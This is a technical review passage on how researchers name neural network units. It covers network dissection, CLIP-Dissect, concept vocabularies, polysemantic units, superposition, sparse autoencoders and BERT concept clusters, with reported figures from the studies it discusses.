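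Adding names can also make explanations worse if the network's features don't track them. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each Broden concept from the features of a ResNet-18. On a scale that adjusts for how common a concept is, the median concept scored 7.6 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for the scene classes that such concepts are meant to explain. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3, mainly by concepts with lower scores, namely toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). The comparison is somewhat unfair, since some concepts had barely more than ten example pictures while the scene classifier had learned from many more. But a method that explains a class with concepts the features hardly track is probably picking up things that merely occur together.

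### CLIP-Dissect

Network dissection needs pictures in which someone has outlined every named thing, so the list of names is tied to the set of pictures. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) separates the two by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the two lists are similar when the phrase fits the picture. Any set of pictures can therefore be used with any list of names.

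1. Run every probe picture and every name through CLIP, and multiply the results to get a table of how well each name fits each picture.
2. Run the same pictures through the network under study, and record each unit's average activation on each picture.
3. Give each unit the name whose column in the table agrees best with the unit's activations.

The measure of agreement that worked best is, for name *t* and unit *k*,

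sim(*t*, *k*) = Σ log(1 + *w*(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)) − log *p*(*t*)

The sum runs over the probe pictures *x*. The weight *w*(*x*) falls from 0.998 for the picture that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability CLIP assigns to the name for that picture, and the last term penalises names that suit many units in the layer. For each picture, the probabilities over the whole list add up to 1 even if none of the names fits, so the method always returns a nearest label.

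Oikarinen and Weng tested how the concept list affects the names assigned to the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each output unit stands for one of the 1,000 classes, so its correct name is known. They kept the network and the pictures fixed, changed the list, and used a language model to measure how close each assigned name was in meaning to the correct one.

| Concept list | Number of names | Average similarity to the true name |
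|---|---|---|
| Broden | about 1,200 | 0.42 |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 0.42 |
| Common English words | 10,000 | 0.47 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's class names | 1,000 | 0.97 |

The last figure is circular as evidence about vocabularies. Training made these units respond to ImageNet's classes, and the names of those classes serve as both the list of possible labels and the correct answers in the test. The figure cannot show that ImageNet's names suit the units inside the network, which were not trained to respond to specified classes.

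It is still a useful check on the method. Given ImageNet's pictures and a list containing the right names, CLIP-Dissect chose exactly the right name for 95 per cent of the units. The low similarity with the other lists must therefore come largely from names missing from those lists. Because the right answer is known, this is about the clearest demonstration of the nearest-label error, in which a unit receives a different name when the correct one is missing.

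The list's content mattered more than its length. The 3,000 common words did no better than Broden's 1,200 names, and the shortest list did best. Part of the remaining gap comes from format, because a list of single words can include "heron" but not "great white heron".

The choice of pictures and the measure of agreement each mattered at least as much as the word list. Going from Broden's names to 20,000 words raised similarity by only 0.11. With the 20,000 words fixed, similarity was 0.37 with CIFAR-100's small pictures of everyday things and animals, 0.39 with Broden's pictures and 0.53 with ImageNet's. With the same words and ImageNet's pictures, replacing the measure of agreement with a plain cosine lowered similarity from 0.53 to 0.28.

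### Wrong labels with the right word on the list

Oikarinen and Weng also examined the output units of a scene classifier. Broden includes the names of 267 of the classifier's 365 classes. Network dissection gave the right name to 44 per cent of those units, and CLIP-Dissect, using the same pictures and list, gave it to 58 per cent. Network dissection mislabelled more than half of the units even though the list contained the right names, so missing words do not explain every bad label.

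The early layers of image networks provide further examples. CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, although "stripes" was on the list and the method gave that label to other units. It labelled another unit "underwater" when "blue" would have been closer, a mistake that human annotators had also made. It missed that a third unit responds to white backgrounds. The method may have chosen "zebra" over "stripes" because CLIP learned from whole pictures and their captions.

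Human raters don't reliably catch such errors. Oikarinen and Weng asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well descriptions fitted units' most activating pictures. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions averaged 3.57, while randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, not far below neutral.

They also propose a cutoff below which a unit counts as uninterpretable, which excludes 30 per cent of the units in one network and 22 per cent in another. They set it using their own ratings, giving 1 to a description that fitted most of a unit's pictures, 0.5 to a partial fit and 0 to a poor one. Units above the cutoff averaged at least 0.75, but units below it still averaged 0.53, so many of the supposedly uninterpretable units had a description that fitted them at least partly. This is direct evidence that a unit with a low matching score can still respond to a recognisable pattern, though the raters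 saw only each unit's ten strongest pictures.

### Letting a program draw the outlines

La Rosa and Gilpin similarly let users choose the concepts for compositional explanations. The user types a list, and a segmentation model, which divides a picture into labelled regions, outlines the listed concepts in every probe picture. The usual search then combines the outlines. An annotator no longer has to outline each new concept thousands of times.

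To test whether the program's outlines were good enough, they explained 512 units of a scene classifier twice, once with human outlines and once with the program's, using the same ADE20K pictures and the same names. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and counted how many labels the two runs shared. From the weakest range to the strongest, the overlap was 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 per cent.

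So in the strongest range, which most methods use to name units, 44 per cent of the labels changed while the vocabulary stayed the same. These explanations contain up to three concepts, so they are not directly comparable with the single labels in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment. But the result suggests that labels are unstable enough that the outlines alone could have caused some of the disagreement between ADE20K and Pascal.

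La Rosa and Gilpin tried to explain the mismatches. Differences in granularity, where both runs probably found the same thing but named it at different levels, accounted for 12 per cent of the concepts. For 4 per cent, the two names shared a parent term in WordNet that was not too general. The other 8 per cent were pairs, such as "mountain" and "hill", that appeared together in more than three-quarters of the relevant pictures. La Rosa and Gilpin could not link "cushion" and "pillow" through WordNet, they said, because it is incomplete.

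Another 17 per cent of the concepts appeared together in more than half of the pictures, and 19 per cent seldom or never did. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute both groups to the limits of the concept list. They show one unit whose pictures share an obvious visual pattern that the list has no word for. For most of the 36 per cent, they inferred this only by ruling out granularity. A polysemantic unit or a badly drawn outline would end up in the same group, and they did not add the missing concepts to see how many mismatches disappeared.

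La Rosa and Gilpin did try this for individual units. One unit had the label "trade name", with a score of 0.093. Its pictures seemed to show shops or shop windows, but ADE20K has no labels for these, so both sets of outlines had led to the lettering on the shopfronts instead. When they added the shop terms and ran the program again, the new terms appeared in the explanation and the score rose. This unit is a real counterpart to the invented one that detected shop displays, and the most direct example of a repaired list in these studies. But they chose the new terms after looking at the unit's pictures, and they measured the improvement on the same collection.

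Freely chosen lists have limits too. The segmentation model has to assign a concept to every pixel, so if the list has no name for an object, the model gives it a wrong one before anyone examines a unit. La Rosa and Gilpin saw vertical tanks labeled as arcade machines for this reason. Adding "background" and "other" to the list helps with some models. Memory use grows with the number of concepts, which rules out testing the 10,000 most common English words. Developers usually tune these models with phrases such as "a photo of a …", which suit objects better than patterns, so a model may not outline "vertical rails" well even if a user adds the phrase to the list.

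### A bird classifier and "pool table"

The most obvious wrong labels come from a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species. La Rosa and Gilpin first explained its 2,048 units using ADE20K's pictures and hand-drawn outlines. The best matches for strong activations included "pool table", with a score of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The researchers describe these concepts as absent from the task.

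The scores are far above the usual threshold of 0.04, so a stricter threshold would not have removed these labels. In a sense the labels are accurate, since the units did respond to pool tables. A unit that uses green foliage to recognise a habitat might well respond to the green cloth on a pool table. But the label "pool table" would not help a researcher understand how the classifier tells one bird from another.

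La Rosa and Gilpin then used pictures of birds and a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts. A hundred people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The average rating for relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30, but the rating for how well the concepts matched the highlighted regions rose only from 3.17 to 3.32. People thus found the irrelevant labels nearly as accurate as the relevant ones. Because the pictures changed along with the list, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

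### Longer lists and lucky matches

When a method keeps only the highest of many scores, adding concepts to the list can raise that score even if every added concept is irrelevant. If a unit's scores for irrelevant concepts followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 20,000 about 4.0. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and related concepts have related scores, but the direction of the effect is the same.

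CLIP-Dissect's test on output units largely avoids this problem. The method chose names by how well they fit the pictures, and Oikarinen and Weng then judged those names by how close they were to the true class name. Irrelevant words would give the method more wrong names to choose from, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.53 is fair evidence that the larger vocabulary contained better names.

The problem is bigger when the same score both selects a label and measures its quality, as intersection over union does. Two of La Rosa and Gilpin's runs, both using ADE20K's pictures and human outlines, come close to a test of list length. In the strongest activation range, the average score was 0.070 with 150 concepts and 0.098 with 847, an increase of 40 per cent. The averages in the four weaker ranges barely changed.

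Scores in the weaker activation ranges didn't change, which is some evidence that the extra names fit strong activations better, since lucky matches would probably raise scores in every range. This isn't conclusive, because explanations of weak activations often default to very common concepts such as "building", which rare additions are unlikely to displace. The longer list was also tested on only 50 randomly chosen units instead of all 512, and scores varied widely from unit to unit.

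None of these studies includes a size-matched control, meaning a list lengthened by the same number of irrelevant names. Broden's list and ImageNet's class names are about equally long, but only the ImageNet list contains the correct names. Researchers could easily build a control for outlined concepts by attaching the outlines of the 697 added concepts to the wrong pictures. This would keep the outlines' sizes and shapes but destroy any connection with what the unit responds to. If the real additions raised the scores much more than the scrambled ones, the original list was missing concepts that the units respond to. The same comparison would show how many unmatched units cross the threshold by chance.

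It would also help to judge labels on pictures that weren't used to choose them. Some recent work on language models does this with texts. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses the same kind of score as Chiaburu and colleagues, the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and calculates it on held-out texts. An explanation chosen because it scored well by chance on one set of texts should score worse on another.

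The choice of score also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests whether a measure's score gets worse, as it should, when a concept loses some of its correct labels or gains false ones. One common form of correlation, calculated on a unit's top examples plus some random ones, fails the test with added labels, so it can rate an overly broad description as highly as an accurate one. Most studies with human raters have a similar weakness, because they don't test whether the unit also responds to other examples of the thing described. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng knew of no human study that used a measure that passes both tests.

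Studies published in 2026 still treat the fixed list as a known problem. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) calls the labelled collections behind such methods "costly and subjective". But a costly or subjective list is not necessarily incomplete, and a low score on held-out examples could mean either that the list lacked the right name or that the unit had no single concept to name.

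## What the labels leave unexplained, and polysemantic units as another cause

Matching units to labels one at a time doesn't show how much a network depends on whatever the labels miss. Some methods therefore try to reproduce the network's answers from the listed concepts, and whatever they can't reproduce is the *remainder*. A list that lacks important concepts should leave a large remainder, but other things can enlarge it too. A unit can also go unmatched even when the list names everything that activates it.

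### Rebuilding a classifier's answers from labels

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) splits the predictions of a ResNet-18 scene classifier into a labelled component and an unlabelled component. It uses photographs from ADE20K and 112 kinds of objects and object parts, each of which appears in at least 150 training photographs.

1. Record the network's answer for every picture.
2. Train a linear model to predict that answer from the annotators' labels alone, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
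3. Keep those weights, and add a second linear model that uses the network's own features, but only through a few directions.

The score for each possible answer is then

score(*x*) = *W* · *A*(*x*) + *V* · (*U* · *f*(*x*))

Here *A*(*x*) is a row of ones and zeros marking which objects are present in picture *x*, and *f*(*x*) holds the activations of the network's last layer before the output. *U* picks out the few unlabelled directions, while *W* and *V* are weights. The order of training matters because, if both parts were trained together, the second could reproduce the network by itself without using the labels.

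| Network | Possible answers | Reproduced from labels alone | With unlabelled directions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, indoor or outdoor | 2 | 95.7% | Not needed |
| Scenes, in broad groups | 16 | 46.2% | Over 75%, with 8 directions |
| Birds, ordinary network | 200 | 26.6% | Over 80%, with 32 directions |
| Birds, concept bottleneck | 200 | 29.4% | Over 80%, with 8 directions |

Six labels almost fully explain how the network tells indoors from outdoors. Sky, trees and buildings count towards "outdoor", and floors, walls and ceilings towards "indoor". When the network sorts scenes into 16 groups, the labels reproduce less than half of its answers. But a linear model that used all of the network's features reproduced only 78.0 per cent on these pictures, so about 22 points of the shortfall are not due to the vocabulary. Better labels might recover the other 32 points.

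The results for individual groups suggest that missing words explain only some of those 32 points. The labels reproduced 99 per cent of the "home or hotel" answers but none of the answers for seven of the 16 groups. One of the seven is "mountains, deserts and sky", although "mountain" and "sky" are both on the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ADE20K has many more pictures of homes than of some other scenes. A sparse model trained on such a collection gains little from predicting a rare group.

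The list was also much narrower than Broden. It had no colours, textures, materials or scenes, and it dropped most of the rarer objects, so part of the remainder may consist of concepts that Broden names.

The researchers looked at the pictures that most activated the unlabelled directions. Some showed castle-like buildings, golf courses or shop windows, all of which are easy to describe in English. Shop windows are a convincing example of a missing concept, because La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit in another scene classifier that seemed to detect them but was labelled "trade name".

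Other directions seem to stand for whole answers. In the bird network, some corresponded to single species (roadrunners, scissor-tailed flycatchers and rock wrens) for which the labels alone had never reproduced the network's answer. One would expect this from a second model trained to correct the first one's mistakes. Such a direction shows which answers the labels got wrong, but not which features of a roadrunner the network used.

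### Why a remainder is not a count of missing concepts

An earlier method splits up the network's weights instead of its answers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, trained a linear detector for each of 660 objects and parts in Broden. They then wrote the weights *w* that a scene classifier uses for one answer as a sum of detectors plus a remainder *r*:

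*w* = *s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*q*ₙ + *r*

Each *q* is the direction for one concept, and each *s* is that concept's weight in the answer. The method adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the remainder, *r*. For a picture of a living room, walls contributed 24.8 per cent of the score, sofas 9.3 per cent, tables 6.25 per cent and the remainder 40.2 per cent.

For a topiary garden, the remainder was 46.0 per cent, and the labelled part also looks doubtful. Hedges contributed 21.0 per cent, but the explanation also included "tail" (6.6 per cent) and "sheep" (4.5 per cent). Gardeners often cut topiary into animal shapes, so the network may have features for sculpted bushes that the method could describe only with the nearest labels. If so, the remainder understates how much is missing from the list of labels, because the method counts part of the missing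 concept as explained.

The remainder also contains things that have names. The method allows only positive weights, so it cannot count the absence of sky as evidence for "living room", whereas ELUDE can. The detectors also make mistakes, with average precision ranging from 0.63 for AlexNet to 0.80 for ResNet-50. Whatever a detector misses about sofas ends up in the remainder, even though "sofa" is on the list.

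Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, come closer to testing the vocabulary itself. A concept bottleneck model has to make its decision from a layer of listed concepts. They converted existing networks into models of this kind by training a concept activation vector for each concept and classifying pictures only by how far they lie along those vectors. A second version adds a correction, *r*, that can use all of the network's activations:

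score(*x*) = *g*(concept values of *x*) + *r*(*f*(*x*))

The original network was 70.1 per cent accurate on CIFAR-100. With 170 concepts from Broden, accuracy was 52.0 per cent, and the correction raised it to 68.0. The researchers also replaced the Broden concepts with 527 phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as the fact that cats have whiskers. This raised accuracy without the correction to 60.0 per cent, closing 44 per cent of the gap between the Broden result and the original network.

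The longer list accounted for nearly half of the remainder, but missing words may not explain all of that gain. The new vectors came from CLIP's text encoder instead of from example pictures, so the detectors changed along with the list. Also, 527 directions preserve more of the network's activations than 170 do, whatever their names are. Testing a list of 527 unrelated phrases would show how much of the gain comes from the number of directions alone.

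Short lists can also leave very little unexplained. For a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign, eight dermatology terms gave a score of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The score is the probability of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one. On another collection of skin photographs, the same terms gave 0.736 and the original network 0.821, a gap about five times as large. Either the concept vectors worked less well on the new photographs, or classifying them required something the eight terms don't cover.

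Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *completeness score* for a set of concepts:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. Calculated the same way, the scores on CIFAR-100 are about 0.74 for the 170 Broden concepts and 0.85 for the 527 phrases.

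One of their examples shows why the size of a remainder is a poor guide to the number of missing concepts. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of ten features are present, and each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows nine of the features can only guess, because the answer always depends on the tenth. Nine of the ten concepts therefore have a completeness of 0, and adding the last one raises it to 1.

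The example also applies to networks that use the listed concepts nonlinearly. A weighted sum cannot reproduce the odd-or-even rule even with all ten features, so a linear method would leave a large remainder even though no concept was missing. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by predicting from the concepts with a small neural network. ELUDE, the decomposition of weights and the post-hoc bottleneck all use linear sums, which are easier to interpret but leave any nonlinear use of the concepts in the remainder.

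### When the unlabelled part knows the labels

Labels can leave much of a network's behaviour unexplained even when the network's builders chose the vocabulary. ELUDE examines a concept bottleneck for birds that has a layer with 112 outputs, each trained to predict one listed attribute, such as the colour of the bill. The labels reproduced only 29.4 per cent of the network's predictions, barely more than for an ordinary network. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to the exact values of the outputs. An output for "orange bill" can be 0.83 for one species and 0.91 for another. Both values mean "yes", but the rest of the network can still use the difference between them, an effect researchers call *leakage*.

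*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats a list of 112 attributes for the same collection of birds as complete, because together the attributes determine the species. ELUDE's low figures for birds probably come more from leakage, the simple linear model and having about 17 training pictures per species than from gaps in the list. A list can also be complete for a task without describing how a particular network does it. A network might identify species by a feather pattern that no attribute mentions, and the attributes could still reproduce its answers.

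Leakage can also happen in the unlabelled part. Marcou and colleagues study bottlenecks with an extra channel for information that the listed concepts miss. The network also uses this channel to produce its answer, and some of the information in it concerns the listed concepts. When a user corrects a mistaken concept, the channel may still contain the mistake, so the answer may not change. Their model estimates how the channel's variables vary with the listed concepts and updates both together.

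A network's use of an unlabelled channel therefore overstates what the vocabulary lacks. But one feature of their tests could help to interpret what the labels leave unexplained. They deliberately cut the bird list from 112 attributes to 22, and a list for 50 kinds of animal from 85 to 9, so they knew exactly which concepts were missing. Someone could do the same with ELUDE by hiding "bed" from the list and checking whether one of the unlabelled directions detects beds.

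### The rotation test

In ELUDE, the number of unlabelled directions affected whether people could make sense of them. With one or two directions, the pictures that activated each one had no recognisable theme. With four or eight, some directions had clear themes, such as castle-like buildings. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that too few directions may force each one to encode several concepts. A network's own units could also encode several concepts, which would make them hard to name however many concepts the list of labels covered.

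The rotation test shows that mixing a layer's units can by itself remove most concept matches. Zhou and colleagues, writing about network dissection, describe two hypotheses. Rotating the layer's axes should reduce the number of matched concepts if training aligns concepts with single units, but should not affect it if nearly any direction in the layer is as interpretable as any other.

Suppose unit *A* detects cars and unit *B* detects beds. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees replaces them with 0.71*A* + 0.71*B* and 0.71*A* − 0.71*B*. The first now responds to both cars and beds. No information is lost, since adding or subtracting the new values recovers the old ones, but the score for "car" falls because half of the strongest activity is now on beds.

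Randomly rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer mixed all 256 units at once and cut the number of matched concepts by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, the count fell steadily as the angle grew. To check that later layers could still use the information, the researchers retrained them on the rotated activations and, separately, on the unrotated ones. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with rotation and 51.9 per cent without.

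The pictures, the labels and the information in the layer were the same throughout, so missing words can't explain the lost matches. The test is therefore the best evidence for the rival explanation, but it doesn't show that the units unmatched before the rotation were mixtures. A unit that detected shop windows would have been unmatched both before and after, so losing it would not have affected the count.

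A second experiment suggests that mixing also varies between networks even when nobody rotates their axes. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. This version was about as accurate as the standard one but matched far fewer concepts. The researchers suspect that the rescaling lets a network rotate its axes freely as it learns.

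### More concepts than units

*Superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, is one proposed cause of polysemantic units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, stresses that people observe polysemantic units, while superposition is a theory of their cause. The 45-degree rotation produces polysemantic units without superposition, because there are two units for the two concepts.

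For an example of superposition, take a layer with four units and six concepts. Each concept activates a different pair of units:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only one concept is present at a time, the active pair of units identifies it, but neither unit does so alone because each responds to three concepts. If a car and a horse appear together, all four units are active, and the layer cannot distinguish this from a bed with a boat. The arrangement therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

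A unit that responds to several concepts can end up with the wrong label or none at all. Suppose unit 1's mask in network dissection covers the usual 0.5 per cent of the image area. If cars, beds and trees each cover 5 per cent of that area and share the mask equally, each scores 0.167 / (0.5 + 5 − 0.167), or 0.03. That is too low for a match, even though all three words are on the list. A unit that detected only cars would score 0.10. If each concept covered 2 per cent of the area instead, the mixed unit's three scores would rise to 0.07, and the method would name the unit after whichever concept scored slightly higher.

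### Separating the mixture

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the six concepts from the four units. It rewrites the layer's activations as a few active features from a larger set, then rebuilds the activations from them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. With *x* for the activations and *a* for the features, and leaving out one constant,

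*a* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)  and  *x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

Training makes the rebuilt activations *x̂* as close as possible to *x* while penalising the total activity of the features:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (sum of the features)

In the example, an autoencoder with six features could give each feature the weights from one row of the table and a constant of −1. When a car is present, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0), so the car feature gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The features for bed, tree, lamp and boat each share one unit with the car feature and get 1 − 1 = 0. The horse feature gets −1, which is set to 0. Only the car feature is active, and multiplying its value by its row restores the activations. If a car and a horse were present together, every feature would be active and the autoencoder would fail to restore the activations.

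A sparse autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, so its features have no names until someone looks at what activates each one and describes it. This means that although it can separate concepts mixed together in one unit, it cannot supply a word that the label vocabulary is missing.

It cannot always undo the mixing either. In the form above, each feature is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature can therefore isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. Several features together can isolate more concepts, but not one whose examples surround examples of something else. The same limit can make it impossible to separate a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one.

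An interpretable set of features may also reveal little about the network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders and probes can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Before concluding that a unit is a mixture of the features an autoencoder finds in it, a researcher should check whether a network with random weights gives equally convincing ones.

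### Neurons that researchers had written off

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic units, and many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. In late 2026, several groups argued that this was partly a mistake. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which disputed evidence he had helped collect. Much of that evidence concerned InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Its best-known polysemantic unit responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and early researchers found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

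Cammarata changed the network's architecture, using other engineers' improvements for helping deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds. Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty in interpreting neurons to faults in the architecture, which weak tools made look worse.

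If that is right, it undercuts both explanations of those units. The change made them interpretable without adding any words to the vocabulary, so the old units did not merely lack a name. The cause was also not a shortage of neurons, which is the superposition theory's explanation. However, nameable neurons are easy to find in the last layer because it feeds directly into classes that have English names.

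For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. An automated project he started in 2023 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included.

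He believes most of the remaining cases come from neurons that extend to related things as training goes on. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These are connected by how the neuron developed rather than by a meaning that a dictionary would record, so someone who saw only the final examples might miss the connection and call the neuron polysemantic. A method with a fixed list would probably report it as unmatched or name it after one of the three.

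*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons do instead of what activates them. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total from which the model computes its next word. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

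One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the output toward "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, though it looks polysemantic from the inputs alone. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't include "John", an ordinary English word, because the method used only inputs. WordNet would not have helped much, since it groups words by meaning and so lists the different Johns separately.

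Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description can be enough to make that distinction. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Most neurons had a single dominant role, but Tigges and colleagues call some "genuinely polysemantic".

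*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026), however, reports that even the language-model neurons most closely tied to one concept consistently respond to others, typically at different strengths. This may be compatible with the Goodfire results, which concern mainly strong activations. If image networks behave the same way, network dissection could give a unit a label that fits its strongest responses and none of the rest, because the method looks only at the top 0.5 per cent of the unit's activity.

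These studies make it risky to treat an earlier judgment that a unit was uninterpretable as evidence for superposition. They also don't show that English usually lacked a word for what such units represented. The descriptions that worked were phrases and sentences in plain English, which suggests that many neurons had failed to match because researchers expected a single short label or examined only the inputs. Most of the evidence comes from language models, so the same percentages may not hold for the image units that Broden left unlabelled.

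### Telling a missing word from a mixed unit

The images that most activate a unit may not show whether it responds to one unnamed concept or to several named ones. Zhou and colleagues show two units in GoogLeNet, one active on horses and dogs and the other on jets and white ellipsoids. They call these generalisations, but another researcher might call both units polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues argue that whether a unit counts as polysemantic always depends on the vocabulary, because the set of inputs that activates a neuron is itself a concept, even if people have no name for it.

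A comment under the Alignment Forum post illustrates this with a hypothetical neuron that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. An observer who had never heard of entropy would see that the neuron is more active when a system is warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, and would conclude that it must be polysemantic.

The two explanations make different predictions about new inputs. Mu and Andreas's unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is a good example, because they suggested that a single concept, vertical rails, would unite its pictures.

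| Test | Expected if the unit detects vertical rails | Expected if it mixes three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Show it a garden fence | Strong response | Weak response |
| Show it a bus with no rails in view | Weak response | Strong response |
| Paint out the bars of a cradle | Response mostly disappears | Response mostly remains |
| Outline rails in the probe pictures and add the name to the list | One label with a high score | No better than the three old labels joined by OR |
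| Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer | One feature active for all three objects | A separate feature for each object |
| Trace how later layers use the unit | The same use for all three objects | Different uses, depending on which other units are active |

The fence and bus tests are the easiest to run and probably the most informative, since they use pictures that weren't used to choose the description. The autoencoder is less reliable on its own because a large one may split a coherent concept into several features. Finding separate features for cradles and buses would therefore not prove that the unit was a mixture.

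If a unit responds to fences, ladders and radiators as predicted, it has a concept that the list lacked, but a failed prediction rules out only the suggested concept. The unit might still detect something that nobody has thought of, as with the observer who had no notion of entropy. Mu and Andreas judged by eye which of their units had a clear theme that the labels missed and which responded to unrelated things. Tests like these could move units between the two groups, because a theme that looks obvious in a unit's top pictures may not predict its response to a fence, and some apparent mixtures may share a property that the researchers did not notice.

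## Studies that find groupings first and compare them with WordNet afterwards

Some researchers group a network's activations before naming the groups, and then check how many groups match a concept on an existing list. This method can find coherent groups that have no name on any list. The researchers still have to decide how to form the groups and how closely a group must fit a listed concept to count as a match.

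### A thousand groups of words from BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's *representations* of words, then compared the groups with WordNet and several other lists. BERT is a language model from 2018. At each of its twelve layers, every word in a sentence has a representation, a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence, so "board" has one representation in a sentence about carpentry and another in a sentence about company directors.

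1. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and kept about 210,000 occurrences of words. They dropped function words such as "the", words that appeared only once, and words that appeared more than ten times.
2. They ran the sentences through BERT and recorded the representation of each remaining occurrence at a given layer.
3. They put every occurrence in a group of its own, then repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the spread within groups.
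4. They stopped when 1,000 groups were left, an average of 210 occurrences each.

No step uses a dictionary or a grammar. The choice of 1,000 groups is a compromise, because a smaller number would have made the groups very large and a larger number would have left many groups with fewer than five different words. Two standard methods for choosing the number did not produce a reliable result.

The researchers then compared the groups from BERT's last layer with ten kinds of listed concept. A group counted as a match if at least 90 per cent of its occurrences had the same label.

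| Kind of listed concept | Matching groups out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags, such as "person" | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical roles | 87 |
| Position within a phrase | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequences of letters | 20 |
| Psychological word categories | 15 |
| Suffixes | 5 |

WordNet covered 3.9 per cent of the groups. A group can match several lists at once, so the figures for different lists can't be added together.

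Three annotators then examined a random sample of 279 of the same 1,000 groups. They read each group's words in the sentences where they appeared and judged whether the words had something in common. After settling their disagreements, they called 243 groups (87.1 per cent) meaningful. At least 83 per cent of the groups therefore had a theme that people recognised but no match in WordNet, with a sampling error of about four points either way.

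The annotators mostly gave the groups quite specific names. Their 174 different labels included sea animals, places in Germany, ice hockey and characters from *Game of Thrones*. BERT also separated decimal numbers that stood for percentages from those that stood for sums of money.

A group could count as "meaningful" if its words shared only an ending or a hyphen, which is a fairly low standard. The annotators' agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure compares each annotator with the final labels, which the annotators' own answers had shaped, so their agreement with one another may have been lower. Including some groups of randomly chosen words would have shown how often people find a theme where there is none.

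Annotators also judged whether neighbouring groups made sense when combined, as groups of American and British rock bands would. They accepted 142 of 187 pairs, which suggests that BERT's representations contain coherent groupings at several levels of detail and that the 1,000 groups are only one way to divide them.

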